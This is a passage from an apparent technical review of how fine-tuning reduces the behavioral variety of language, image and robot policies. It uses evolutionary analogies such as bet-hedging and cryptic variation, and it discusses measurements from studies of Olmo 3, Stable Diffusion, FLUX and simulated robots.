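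The theorem doesn't guarantee that mean fitness will rise. Fisher accounted separately for a worsening environment, and Grafen adds terms for mutation and for stabilizing selection, which favors intermediate traits. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that mean fitness is certain to rise only if mutation rates are very low, and its model does not include a changing environment.

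The variance in the theorem is also variance in *current* fitness, so a varied population is not necessarily well prepared for new conditions. Suppose something blocks routes A and B, so that only C earns a reward of 1. The variance in the new rewards is p_C·(1 − p_C), or 0.09 for the base policy and about 0.00005 for the policy at β = 0.1. Under the replicator equation, the base policy's mean reward would start rising about 1,700 times faster than the other policy's. Having B makes no difference, because B now earns no more than A.

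This supports the idea that fine-tuning can leave a system less able to adapt, but only if selection continues after the change. The theorem doesn't apply to the many systems that run with frozen weights. Their performance after the change depends on whether the policy takes route C 10% or 0.005% of the time when it meets the obstruction.

### Bet-hedging

*Bet-hedging* keeps several types in a population because the environment varies unpredictably, although keeping them lowers fitness in ordinary times. The classic case is a desert plant whose seeds do not all germinate in the same year. Cohen (1966) calculated what fraction should germinate to give the fastest long-term growth in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*.

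Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, give a simple version of the model. A fraction q of the seeds germinates each year. Each germinated seed leaves Y new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant seed survives the year with probability V. If a fraction p of years are good, the long-term growth rate is

Λ = p·log[(1 − q)V + qY] + (1 − p)·log[(1 − q)V]

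and the best germination fraction is q* = (pY − V)/(Y − V), provided that pY is greater than V. When the yield is high, q* is close to p, so the share of seeds that germinate should roughly match the share of good years.

With Law and Xue's values of Y = 4 and V = 0.9, and good years half the time, about 35% of seeds should germinate. The seed bank then doubles in a good year and shrinks to 58% in a bad one, for an average growth of about 8% a year. The population would die out in the first bad year if every seed germinated, and would shrink by 10% every year if none did. Combining two strategies that each lead to extinction can therefore sustain a growing population.

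A hedge can also help when one type is much better on average. Suppose each year is ordinary with probability 0.9 and bad otherwise. Each type A individual leaves 2 offspring in an ordinary year and 0.1 in a bad one, while each type C individual leaves 0.5 and 2, respectively.

| Population | Ordinary year | Bad year | Average output | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All A | ×2 | ×0.1 | 1.81 | ×1.48 |
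| 90% A, 10% C | ×1.85 | ×0.29 | 1.69 | ×1.54 |
| 50% A, 50% C | ×1.25 | ×1.05 | 1.23 | ×1.23 |
| All C | ×0.5 | ×2 | 0.65 | ×0.57 |

Average output weights the two kinds of year by how often they occur. But growth compounds from year to year, so long-run growth is the *geometric mean*, which is 2^0.9 × 0.1^0.1 for the all-A population. After a century with ten bad years, the population with 10% C is about 38 times as large as the all-A population, despite its lower average output. The best share of C is about 9%, and a population with more than roughly 22% C grows more slowly than one with none.

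*Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* shows that a small population's chance of survival depends on how much its growth rate varies and on the details of the model, as well as on its geometric-mean fitness.

The example assumes that every generation starts with 10% C. If A and C were separate lineages that bred true, C would decline relative to A by an average of about 61% a year and soon disappear. The mix can persist if one genotype produces several types, because surviving parents then recreate it. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* uses the term *bet-hedging* for this arrangement.

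A policy that picks its route at random resembles a bet-hedging genotype, since one set of weights produces every route. But fine-tuning rewards the individual routes, as if they were competing lineages that each produced only their own kind. Training would favor the mix itself only if it compared whole policies over periods that included bad years. If the training data contain only ordinary years, nothing in the reward favors keeping the mix.

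Organisms can also respond to warning signs. In the example, a plant that could predict every year would produce only A before ordinary years and only C before bad ones, and its population would double every year. But sensors use up resources, and the signs may be unreliable or come too late. In models of cells that can either sense their environment or switch type at random, sensing is more useful when conditions change often and unpredictably, and random switching does better when changes are rare. The best switching rate matches how often the environment changes, so if conditions alternate between two states that last 100 hours on average, a cell should have about a 1% chance of switching each hour.

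### When variety pays for a policy

A robot that gets one attempt at each task, with rewards that add up, gains nothing from choosing at random. Suppose the left route works 90% of the time and the right route works the other 10%, and the robot can't tell which case it is in. Always going left succeeds 90% of the time. Going right on a random tenth of attempts lowers that to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The average for any mix lies between the averages of its parts, so it can never exceed the best one. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) notes more generally that if an agent can fully observe its situation, some policy without randomness always maximizes its expected reward.

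Compounding losses can make hedging worthwhile, but only if the system can divide what it has at stake. Suppose a trading program has strategies A and C, which multiply money by the amounts in the table. If it keeps 90% of its money in A and 10% in C, rebalancing every year, its money grows by a factor of 1.54 a year. If it instead puts all its money into one strategy each year, choosing C at random in a tenth of years, the factor is only 1.35, below the 1.48 from always choosing A. A plant can hedge because it has many seeds in the ground at once, but a single robot that can break cannot spread its risk this way, even though its losses are permanent.

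Variety also helps when the system can try again. Eysenbach and Levine study an agent that keeps trying until it produces the one behavior that works. If it produces that behavior with probability π, it needs 1/π attempts on average, and if π is zero it never succeeds. When each behavior has a probability p of being the right one, the agent minimizes the average number of attempts by choosing behaviors in proportion to √p. In the two-route example, the robot should go left 75% of the time and right 25% of the time, which takes 1.6 attempts on average. A 99-to-1 split would take 10.9, and if the robot always went left, it would never get past an obstacle on that side.

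The robot does better still if it remembers what it has tried. Going left first, then right if left fails, takes only 1.1 attempts on average and requires no randomness, so the robot needs a second competent route and some way to notice failure. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning may not teach this. Their agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture and could keep guessing until it was right. It learned to get the training pictures right on the first guess, so it never needed a second one. On new pictures, it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Two modified agents, one that guessed at random after a mistake and one that worked down its list of likely answers, did as well as the original in training and better on new pictures.

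A system that can recognize its situation needs a different kind of variety. It needs a suitable behavior for each situation, but it doesn't need to mix behaviors within one. If the arm can see a box on the left, it should always go right. Recognition can itself fail after a shift, as Ghosh and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. Looking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo, but reading a map works every time in the zoos where the robot trained, so training favors the map. If the robot can read fewer than 95% of new maps, looking through the windows would have been the better method. In this thought experiment, training selects against a useful fallback, but the example isn't evidence of how often that happens.

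Finally, many copies of the same policy may fail together. Suppose 1,000 robots face the same hidden obstacle on the left. If they all go left, they all fail, but if each goes right 10% of the time, about 100 get through. This variation lowers the average number of successes from 900 to 820 if the left route is open nine times in ten and the right route is open only when the left is blocked. Varying the route is therefore worthwhile only if total failure is disproportionately bad, for example because one robot reaching the goal is enough. If each robot faces its own independent obstacle, a large fleet that always goes left is very unlikely to fail completely, so it has little need for variation.

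Using different models only partly solves this problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise because a question has one especially tempting wrong answer, and the study did not test whether fine-tuning caused it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that an analogy with agriculture is not enough to show that relying on one algorithm is bad, and that the strongest case against doing so is informational.

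Training may not properly reward variety even when variety helps the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows this for bonuses given to answers that differ from others in their group. In a group of two answers, the bonus raises both rewards equally, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. In a group of eight, the bonus keeps only three-sevenths of its proper weight. The paper compares this to selection in small populations, where an individual can get ahead by lowering its rivals' success. In an experiment using groups of two, a model was trained to match the spread of people's answers to opinion questions. GRPO moved it toward the majority answer and raised the error from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method, which credits each answer with what it adds to the group, lowered the error to 0.08.

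### Standing and cryptic variation

A population can adapt to new conditions through a new mutation or through *standing variation*, the heritable differences it already has. Adapting from standing variation is usually faster. Suppose a useful mutation occurs in one birth in ten million. In a population of 10,000, a new carrier appears about once every 1,000 generations, and most new carriers' lines die out by chance. If 1% of the population already has the mutation, 100 carriers can start spreading it at once. Similarly, if a policy still uses a fallback 10% of the time, further training can reinforce it immediately.

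*Cryptic variation* consists of heritable differences that have no visible effect until the environment or the genetic background changes. For example, suppose an insect grows a normal wing if the combined effect of many genes exceeds 10, and this effect ranges from 20 to 40 across a population. All the insects grow normal wings, so selection on the wing does not distinguish between them. If heat raises the threshold to 25, insects below that level grow a different wing, and selection can act on the difference.

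The gap between the insects' scores and the threshold is a form of *canalization*, the tendency of development to produce the same result despite genetic or environmental differences. Canalization reduces visible variety but can let hidden variety build up, because selection does not remove mutations that have no effect. A population that looks uniform may therefore contain a lot of hidden variety. The theory does not guarantee that this variety is useful, and many of the traits that emerge from it may be harmful.

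Policies can differ in hidden ways too. Ghosh and colleagues' agents performed equally well in training, and only tests on new pictures showed which could recover from a mistake. A fine-tuned model that always gives the same kind of answer may also retain other methods, as *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* found when it supplied the first step of a solution. But the comparison with cryptic variation fits a collection of separately trained models better than a single model, because a population stores its hidden differences across many individuals. A single model has one set of weights, and more training can overwrite whatever they retain.

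### Limits of the analogy

The bet-hedging model applies mainly to changes that the system cannot detect before it acts. A plant has to set its mix of seeds before it knows what kind of year is coming, but a policy can use a different mix of actions for each situation it recognizes. Always going left when the path looks clear does not hurt the arm's performance in situations where it can see a box and still goes right.

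Fine-tuning also differs from the replicator equation because a neural network's behaviors share parameters. In the equation with constant fitness, one type's success reduces another's share only by raising average fitness. In a network, rewarding the left route on clear paths can also change what the arm does when it detects a box, and evolutionary theory does not predict how. The closest biological parallel is a gene that influences several traits.

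Fine-tuning also has no steady equivalent of mutation, which can recreate a lost type. In Rad and colleagues' model, a behavior with zero probability stays at zero. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* found that correct answers could become so rare in the samples that they received almost no training signal and could not recover. The usual KL penalty does little to bring such answers back. Developers can add a source of variation, as in EVOL-RL, a method from *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) that selects answers by majority vote and rewards novel reasoning.

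Finally, developers can keep a copy of the base model. A population loses a gene variant when its last carrier dies, unless mutation or migration brings it back, but a behavior missing from a fine-tuned model may still exist in the saved base model. The copy is useful only if someone notices the problem and has time to switch models or retrain, so it doesn't help an arm already heading for the box. It also helps less if each new model starts from the previous one. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares later models' inheritance of learned improvements to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. Later models could inherit a narrowed repertoire in the same way.

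## How much variety language and image models lose in fine-tuning

Theory suggests that fine-tuning will narrow a policy, but gives little idea of how much real models narrow or which stage of training causes it. The most detailed measurements come from Olmo 3, because its developers released its training data and a copy of the model from each stage. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these copies, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summarization, programming, math, story writing and questions about contested values.

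### Losses by stage in Olmo 3

The copies come from three lines of training that share one base model. The *Think* line trains the model to reason at length before it answers. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and then RL with verifiable rewards. The *Instruct* line uses the same kinds of stages but trains the model to answer directly, with examples that include output from several GPT models. The *RL-Zero* line applies RL directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

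Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured their variety in four ways. The main measure converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the distance between pairs of answers. The *Vendi score* turns the same vectors into an effective number of different answers, from 1 to 16. Another measure counts distinct words and phrases, and the last uses a classifier to judge whether the answers contradict one another. By the main measure, averaged over the 15 tasks, each stage changed variety by these percentages of the base model's level:

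| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On average, preference fine-tuning was not the main cause of the loss, but it came late and could only remove variety that earlier stages had left. The Instruct model had 62% of the base model's variety before DPO and 39% after, so DPO removed more than a third of what remained. The Think model went from 38% to 34%, losing about a tenth of what remained.

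The loss of variety also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On six of the 15 tasks, the Instruct model lost more variety in DPO than in supervised fine-tuning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it lost 8 points in supervised fine-tuning and 48 in DPO. On story writing, it lost 49 points in supervised fine-tuning and 9 in DPO.

The Instruct line's supervised stage started from the Think model, not the base model, and the Think model had already lost 62% of its variety in its own supervised stage. Supervised fine-tuning therefore reduced variety with the Think dataset but restored about 24 points of it with the Instruct dataset, leaving the Instruct line with a 38% loss. Karouzos and colleagues credit the wider range of sources for the increase, which is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether they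 include written reasoning.

Preference training itself seems to reduce variety somewhat. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) compared models aligned with human or AI feedback to counterparts that had only been instruction fine-tuned. The aligned models were generally less varied in their concepts in two domains with rich data on how people vary. No model of either kind was as varied as people.

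The RL-Zero models probably kept so much of the base model's variety (93%) partly because they were still a lot like the base model. Most had changed little in ability, getting 50–61% of grade-school math problems right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Their variety would otherwise be surprising, because the Olmo developers used no KL penalty in RL, and without one the theory predicts that common behaviors will crowd out rare ones.

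The results for one RL-Zero model are harder to explain away. After longer training on programming rewards, it solved 66.5% of the problems on HumanEval, a standard programming test, at the first attempt, up from 1.6% for the base model. The overall variety of its programs did not fall, but its *correct* programs were very similar to one another.

The choice of measure can reverse the result. On story writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to 2.6 for Think, while the score for distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The Think model was writing much the same few stories in more varied wording. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred Think's stories to the base model's about 97% of the time.

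### Suppressing the written reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think model's answers are alike only because it reasons the same way each time. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning block, which made them answer directly. They report that variety did not recover on any task and conclude that the narrowing is in the weights, not the format.

The data support them for most tasks. On grade-school math, variety was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without it. On PRISM, which covers contested values, variety rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model.

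They overlook an exception, summarization. Without reasoning, the variety of summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. For one set of news articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. But the summaries also got much worse. The share that the judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 13% for the Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% for the news articles. Much of the recovered variety may therefore come from bad summaries.

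The test has a more basic limit for studying fallback behaviors, because Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning text and compared only final answers. A model that reaches the same answer by five different methods would look completely uniform, even though it would need one of the other four if its usual method stopped working.

### Lost errors and lost competence

To separate the removal of errors from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety among all answers with the variety among correct ones. Their measurements for the base model and the final Instruct model give these shares:

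| Task | Variety, all answers | Variety, correct answers | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

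The stated shares of the loss due to real narrowing are 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The IFEval figure is about right, but the MBPP figure looks like a mistake, because 38% is the share that came from removing errors. The same calculation for the Think model gives 95% for IFEval and 65% for MBPP. So real narrowing accounted for most of the loss on both tasks.

HumanEval shows the opposite result, but it is weak evidence. The base model solves so few HumanEval problems that the comparison includes only a small set of its correct programs, probably for the easiest problems. (The paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another.) The Instruct model's correct programs also cover harder problems, which may allow more solutions, so the comparison could hide some narrowing. The other tasks have the same flaw to a lesser degree.

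A comparison of program structure gives similar results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average structural difference between pairs of correct programs fell from 0.93 to 0.69 on MBPP and stayed at 0.59 on HumanEval.

Board games allow a cleaner test, because a computer can list every optimal move. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, used tic-tac-toe and three variants of it, and asked how much variety a policy has to give up in order to play well. Suppose a position has n legal moves, of which k are optimal, and the policy plays an optimal move with probability p. Its entropy is highest if it spreads p evenly over the optimal moves and the rest evenly over the others, which gives

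H_max = h(p) + p·log₂ k + (1 − p)·log₂(n − k)

where h(p) is the entropy of the choice between playing well and playing badly. With six legal moves, three of them optimal, a random player has an entropy of 2.58 bits. A player who is right 90% of the time can still have 2.05 bits, and a perfect player 1.58. In this position, perfect play costs one bit of variety. A policy that always makes the same optimal move has zero bits, so it has given up another 1.58 bits for no gain in accuracy.

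Sha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which was already instruction-tuned, on examples that gave one optimal move per position. The model's variety fell steeply in the first few passes through the data, before its accuracy was high, and ended up well below the ceiling. They trained another version on the same positions, with the same number of examples, but used all the optimal moves as targets. Its variety stayed closer to the ceiling. When its training examples also contained written reasoning about each legal move, this version was about as accurate on trained positions as the single-move version with reasoning, and considerably more varied. Without the reasoning, it was often less accurate.

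Part of the distance from the ceiling exists because they estimated entropy from only eight sampled moves per position, and small samples make a policy look less varied than it is. A perfect player who chose evenly among three moves would score about 1.4 bits on average instead of 1.58. But this affects both versions, so it can't explain the difference between them.

The result suggests that much of the narrowing in supervised fine-tuning is avoidable and comes from showing the model one right answer when there are several. This is consistent with what happened to Olmo with its two teachers. It is not direct evidence about preference fine-tuning, since the board-game study didn't use preferences.

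Sampling more randomly does little to restore variety in a narrowed model. When Sha and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 0.8, the entropy of whole games rose by 0.73 for the original model but only 0.09 for the fine-tuned one. Some prompting methods recover variety, but other prompts reduce it. The original model produced 96 different games out of 200 against a simple opponent, but only 6 when given a prompt that an automatic optimizer had written to improve its play. Turning on written reasoning also lowered variety in 21 of 24 comparisons, often with no gain in accuracy. Narrow outputs therefore don't always mean that training has narrowed the model.

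### Image generators

Studies of image generators provide more direct evidence about preferences, because their rewards usually come from models that predict which pictures people will like. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, with rewards of this kind. They compared ordinary GRPO, GRPO with a KL penalty, several published remedies and their own method, DRIFT. For the older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a reward model called PickScore, the main results were:

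| | Perceptual difference between images | Effective number of images | Generalized recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.75 | 79 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| GRPO | 0.38 | 37 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.42 | 44 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| DRIFT | 0.57 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

Generalized recall appears to measure how much of the original model's range the tuned model still covers, since the original scores exactly 1. It is therefore the closest of these measures to measuring a behavioral repertoire, and it fell the most. In the example images, subjects look alike and scenes repeat the same composition. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the newer generator, lost even more, with generalized recall falling to 0.07 under GRPO.

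DRIFT changes fine-tuning in three ways. For each update, it generates twice as many images as it needs and keeps a cluster of similar ones, so that outliers with extreme rewards don't dominate. It adds random noise to the numerical form of the prompt. It also adds a reward bonus for images that differ from the others in their group, and caps the bonus so that the model doesn't learn to make images that are merely strange.

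DRIFT preserved 52% of the variety that ordinary GRPO removed from Stable Diffusion 1.5 when measured by perceptual difference, but only 19% by the effective number of images and 12% by generalized recall. The first figure overstates the benefit because DRIFT's bonus uses the same measure of perceptual difference. By the other two measures, DRIFT was hardly more varied than GRPO with a plain KL penalty, and its main advantage was a much higher reward.

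Liu and colleagues say that DRIFT needs extra computation to generate and compare the additional images. On a standard measure of image fidelity, it also did slightly worse than the other methods with the older generator, though slightly better with the newer one. Their proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged is hard to accept, because in their own derivation the bonuses add up to a reward for how much the finished image differs from its group, and such a reward can change which image scores highest. DRIFT more likely works by changing the training target.

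In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) attribute more of the loss of variety to the reward model. The one they used, HPS-v2.1, overrates smooth, glossy images, somewhat as human raters favor familiar text. They noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the model's score for an overly glossy picture, bringing it closer to human judgment. Their method, D²-Align, replaces such hand-picked words with a learned correction. It freezes the generator while learning a vector that shifts the reward model's representation of every prompt, then fine-tunes the generator on the corrected reward.

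The D²-Align paper introduces DivGenBench to measure the loss of variety, using 3,200 prompts that each ask for a particular kind of face, artistic style, layout or photographic tone. It compares versions of FLUX.1-dev, another open image generator, fine-tuned with D²-Align and with existing methods such as DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. GenEval, in the last column, tests whether an image contains the objects the prompt describes.

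| | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety | HPS-v2.1 reward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before fine-tuning | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 | 0.517 |
| D²-Align | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 | 0.636 |

Flow-GRPO had the highest reward but lost three-quarters of the original model's style coverage. Some of the tuned models drew nearly the same face for prompts that described different people, and kept their usual style when the prompt asked for black and white. D²-Align matched or exceeded the original model on all the variety measures, but it scored lower on the reward than the two GRPO methods. It also needed an extra training stage, in which the correction took about 2,000 steps to become reliable, and its GenEval score was slightly below the original model's.

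These results are more direct evidence about competence than the spread of answers to a single prompt. A model that draws only color photographs when the prompt just mentions a dog may still be able to draw a black-and-white one. But if it produces a color photograph when someone explicitly asks for black and white, it has lost a skill, or at least an ordinary request no longer elicits it. The drop in GenEval scores also suggests a loss of this kind.

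But the loss depended a lot on the reward. When Chen and colleagues added a second reward for matching the prompt, Flow-GRPO's style coverage was 0.133 and its tonal variety was 0.316, both much closer to the original. A good part of the loss therefore seems to come from rewarding how a picture looks without checking whether it matches the prompt.

### Cases where fine-tuning does not narrow a model

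An early blog post from the AI safety company Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, questioned whether RLHF was responsible for the loss of variety. Users had noticed that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model, strongly favored 97 when asked for a random number up to 100, and many attributed this to RLHF. OpenAI later revealed that it had made the model by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples rather than RLHF. The Conjecture researchers tried the same prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and it did not strongly favor 97. Across a handful of prompts, they found that the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

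The post was right that supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model more than preference training does, as the Think line of Olmo later confirmed. But its evidence is thin as a defense of RLHF, because it measured the entropy of only a single next token on very few prompts. A commenter objected that stories can differ at every word and still all end in a wedding party, and token entropy would miss that similarity. Olmo's stories have this problem in practice, since their wording is fresh but their content is similar. The post also notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which came out after most of the post had been written, describes an RLHF model with lower entropy.

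*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* provides better evidence because it compares models with people. It uses the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If people split 60/30/10 over three options, two of them agree 46% of the time. If a model splits 90/5/5, two of its answers agree about 82% of the time. Dividing the model's figure by the human figure gives a ratio of 1.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model is as varied as people, and a ratio below 1 indicates *over-dispersion*, meaning that the model is more varied than people.

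The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. One model first got worse, reaching a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before recovering, so a small dataset can do harm. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on human solutions to programming problems. Two models started out too uniform on these problems and two too varied, and all four moved toward the human level.

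A theorem in the paper explains why. The gap between the model's collision probability and the target's can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. If that divergence falls to 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. A model that learns its target distribution well must therefore have about as much variety as the target. Supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow a model, and the result depends mostly on how varied the training data are and how well the model learns them. Data from thousands of survey respondents, for example, are more varied than data from two teacher models.

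This does not rule out harm from preference fine-tuning, whose ideal result is a reweighted policy rather than a copy of any population. A model can also match the amount of variety in people's answers while favoring different options. If a model splits 10/30/60 across three options where people split 60/30/10, both have the same collision probability, which is the chance that two random answers match.

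### Similarity across companies' models

Karouzos and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that aligned models across many families and sizes produce very similar outputs. Different companies' models often give similar responses even to open-ended questions, which have no single right answer. The similarity thus extends beyond the shared mistakes that Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions. If one model loses a behavior, other companies' models may lack it too.

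Similarity between finished models isn't enough to identify which part of training caused it. Developers train on much of the same web text and on the output of each other's models. For example, an American nonprofit fine-tuned Olmo 3 on text from Alibaba's QwQ, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's GPT models. Preferences could add to the similarity if different companies' raters like the same things, but separating that effect from the effect of shared data would require comparing the companies' base models.

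### Variety and repeated attempts

The Olmo study includes one test of whether variety is useful. It uses *majority voting*, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is taken as final. With 16 answers per question, the base model's accuracy on grade-school math rose from 56% to 80%. The Think model started at 93% and gained 0.4 points.

A fairer comparison holds accuracy fixed. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% right at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the variety among correct solutions, but voting counts only final answers, and all correct solutions to an algebra problem have the same one, so a second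 correct method adds no more votes than a repeat of the first. Voting works best when the wrong answers are scattered and none can win, so the larger gain may well have come from variety in the errors.

Voting can also backfire. On TruthfulQA it lowered the accuracy of nearly every model, because a misconception was often the most common answer.

Voting gives a model more attempts at the same problem under the same conditions. None of these studies tested whether a model could find another solution when its usual one was unavailable. The tic-tac-toe policies always played by the rules they had trained on, so their usual optimal moves kept working and they never needed others. The measurements show that fine-tuning often removes competent alternatives from a model's normal output, but not that those alternatives would have helped under distribution shift.

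## Experiments with robots and simulated agents

Many robot tasks have a known list of solutions, such as the routes around an obstacle, so researchers can count how many remain after fine-tuning. They can also break a motor or add a wall and see whether the remaining solutions help. Few experiments do both. Those that count solutions usually don't test the robot in conditions it never trained in, and the best-known experiments with unforeseen damage involve no fine-tuning.

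### How many solutions remain

Longhini and colleagues counted solutions on five simulated robot tasks, including the two with 2 and 24 routes. On each task, they took a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations and fine-tuned it with task rewards. *Direct* fine-tuning, which they tried in two versions, changes the policy's own weights. The other two methods leave those weights frozen. A *residual* policy learns small corrections to the actions, and a *steering* policy learns to choose the noise from which the diffusion process starts.

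The table shows how many solutions each policy could carry out with at least 80% success, averaged over three training runs:

| Task | Known solutions | Base policy | Residual | Steering | Direct (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a ball behind an obstacle | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Stand a peg upright from either side | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 and 1 |
| Walk on four legs to any of four goals | 4 | 0 | 3.7 | 1 | 1.3 and 1.7 |
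| Do three kitchen chores in any order | 24 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 and 1 |
| Cross a field of obstacles | 24 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 6.3 and 1 |

Only the obstacle field shows a clear loss of competence. On the other four tasks, the base policy attempted several solutions but was not reliable at any of them. For example, it stood the peg upright only 14% of the time, working from both sides about equally often. With residual corrections it succeeded every time, but always from the same side. The corrections removed no reliable fallback on this task, but they did remove a second solution that more training could have improved.

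Training seems to favor the shorter routes through the obstacle field, but solutions can also disappear when all of them are equally rewarded. In a toy problem, Longhini and colleagues trained a policy to move a point to any of four equally rewarded goals, then rotated the goals by 22.5 degrees and fine-tuned the policy. Direct fine-tuning raised the success rate to 100%, but the policy covered an average of only 2.3 goals. After a 45-degree rotation, it covered 1.7. This fits the theoretical result that policy gradients favor the more common of two equally good outcomes.

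Steering also shows that a system can stop using a solution without losing it. The steered arm reliably followed only two routes through the obstacle field, but the frozen base policy could still follow 20. Engineers who noticed a blocked route could switch off the steering to recover those routes, though the success rate would be slightly lower. After direct fine-tuning, they could recover them this way only if they had saved a copy of the old weights.

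### A reward for telling behaviors apart

To preserve more solutions, Longhini and colleagues add a reward for behaviors that an observer could tell apart. Their method, *Behavioral Mode Discovery*, works as follows:

1. Before each attempt, the system draws a code z at random from a small set and keeps it for the whole attempt.
2. The steering policy chooses noise based on the code and the robot's current state s, and the frozen base policy turns that noise into an action.
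3. A classifier looks at the state that results and estimates the probability q(z|s) of each code.
4. The robot receives a bonus of log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that code in the first place.

Suppose there are four equally likely codes. If each leads to a different route, the classifier can identify the code with certainty, and the bonus is log 4, or about 1.39. If two codes lead left and two lead right, the classifier can only narrow the code down to two, and the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69. If every code leads left, the classifier can only guess, and the bonus is zero. The average bonus is a lower bound on the *mutual information* between codes and states, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the toy problem, the average bonus was 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06 for policies that had learned to reach one, two and four goals.

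For the first 200 rounds of training, the robot receives only this bonus, so the codes can spread out over the solutions the base policy already contains. Training then adds the task reward and weights the bonus by λ. If the task reward were present from the start, the policy could settle on one solution before the codes had separated. The same bonus can be used with residual or direct fine-tuning.

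The bonus preserved more of the base policy's behaviors, but not all of them. On the obstacle field, it raised the number of reliable routes from 1 to 7.3 with residual fine-tuning, from 2 to 10 with steering, and from 6.3 to 9.7 with direct fine-tuning. Steering did best, but still had only half of the base policy's 20 routes. Its entropy was 0.58, close to the base policy's 0.63, so comparing entropy alone would have missed most of the loss. On the peg task with the bonus, the policy learned to use both sides under residual fine-tuning but still used only one under direct fine-tuning. In the kitchen, the bonus raised the number of solutions the steered robot covered from 1 to 2.3 but lowered its success rate from 99% to 82%.

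The type of bonus matters. When Longhini and colleagues gave the four-legged robot a standard entropy bonus or a novelty bonus, it still walked to only one goal. With the mutual-information bonus, it covered an average of 3.7 goals.

Because the bonus does not depend on how much task reward a behavior earns, it could protect a slow detour that methods protecting only high-reward answers would leave out. But the bonus also rewards any difference the classifier can detect, including a trivial one. The classifier sometimes assigned two codes to slightly different paths to the same goal, which left another goal without a code. Raising λ also lowered success on the peg task, because the bonus began to outweigh the task reward.

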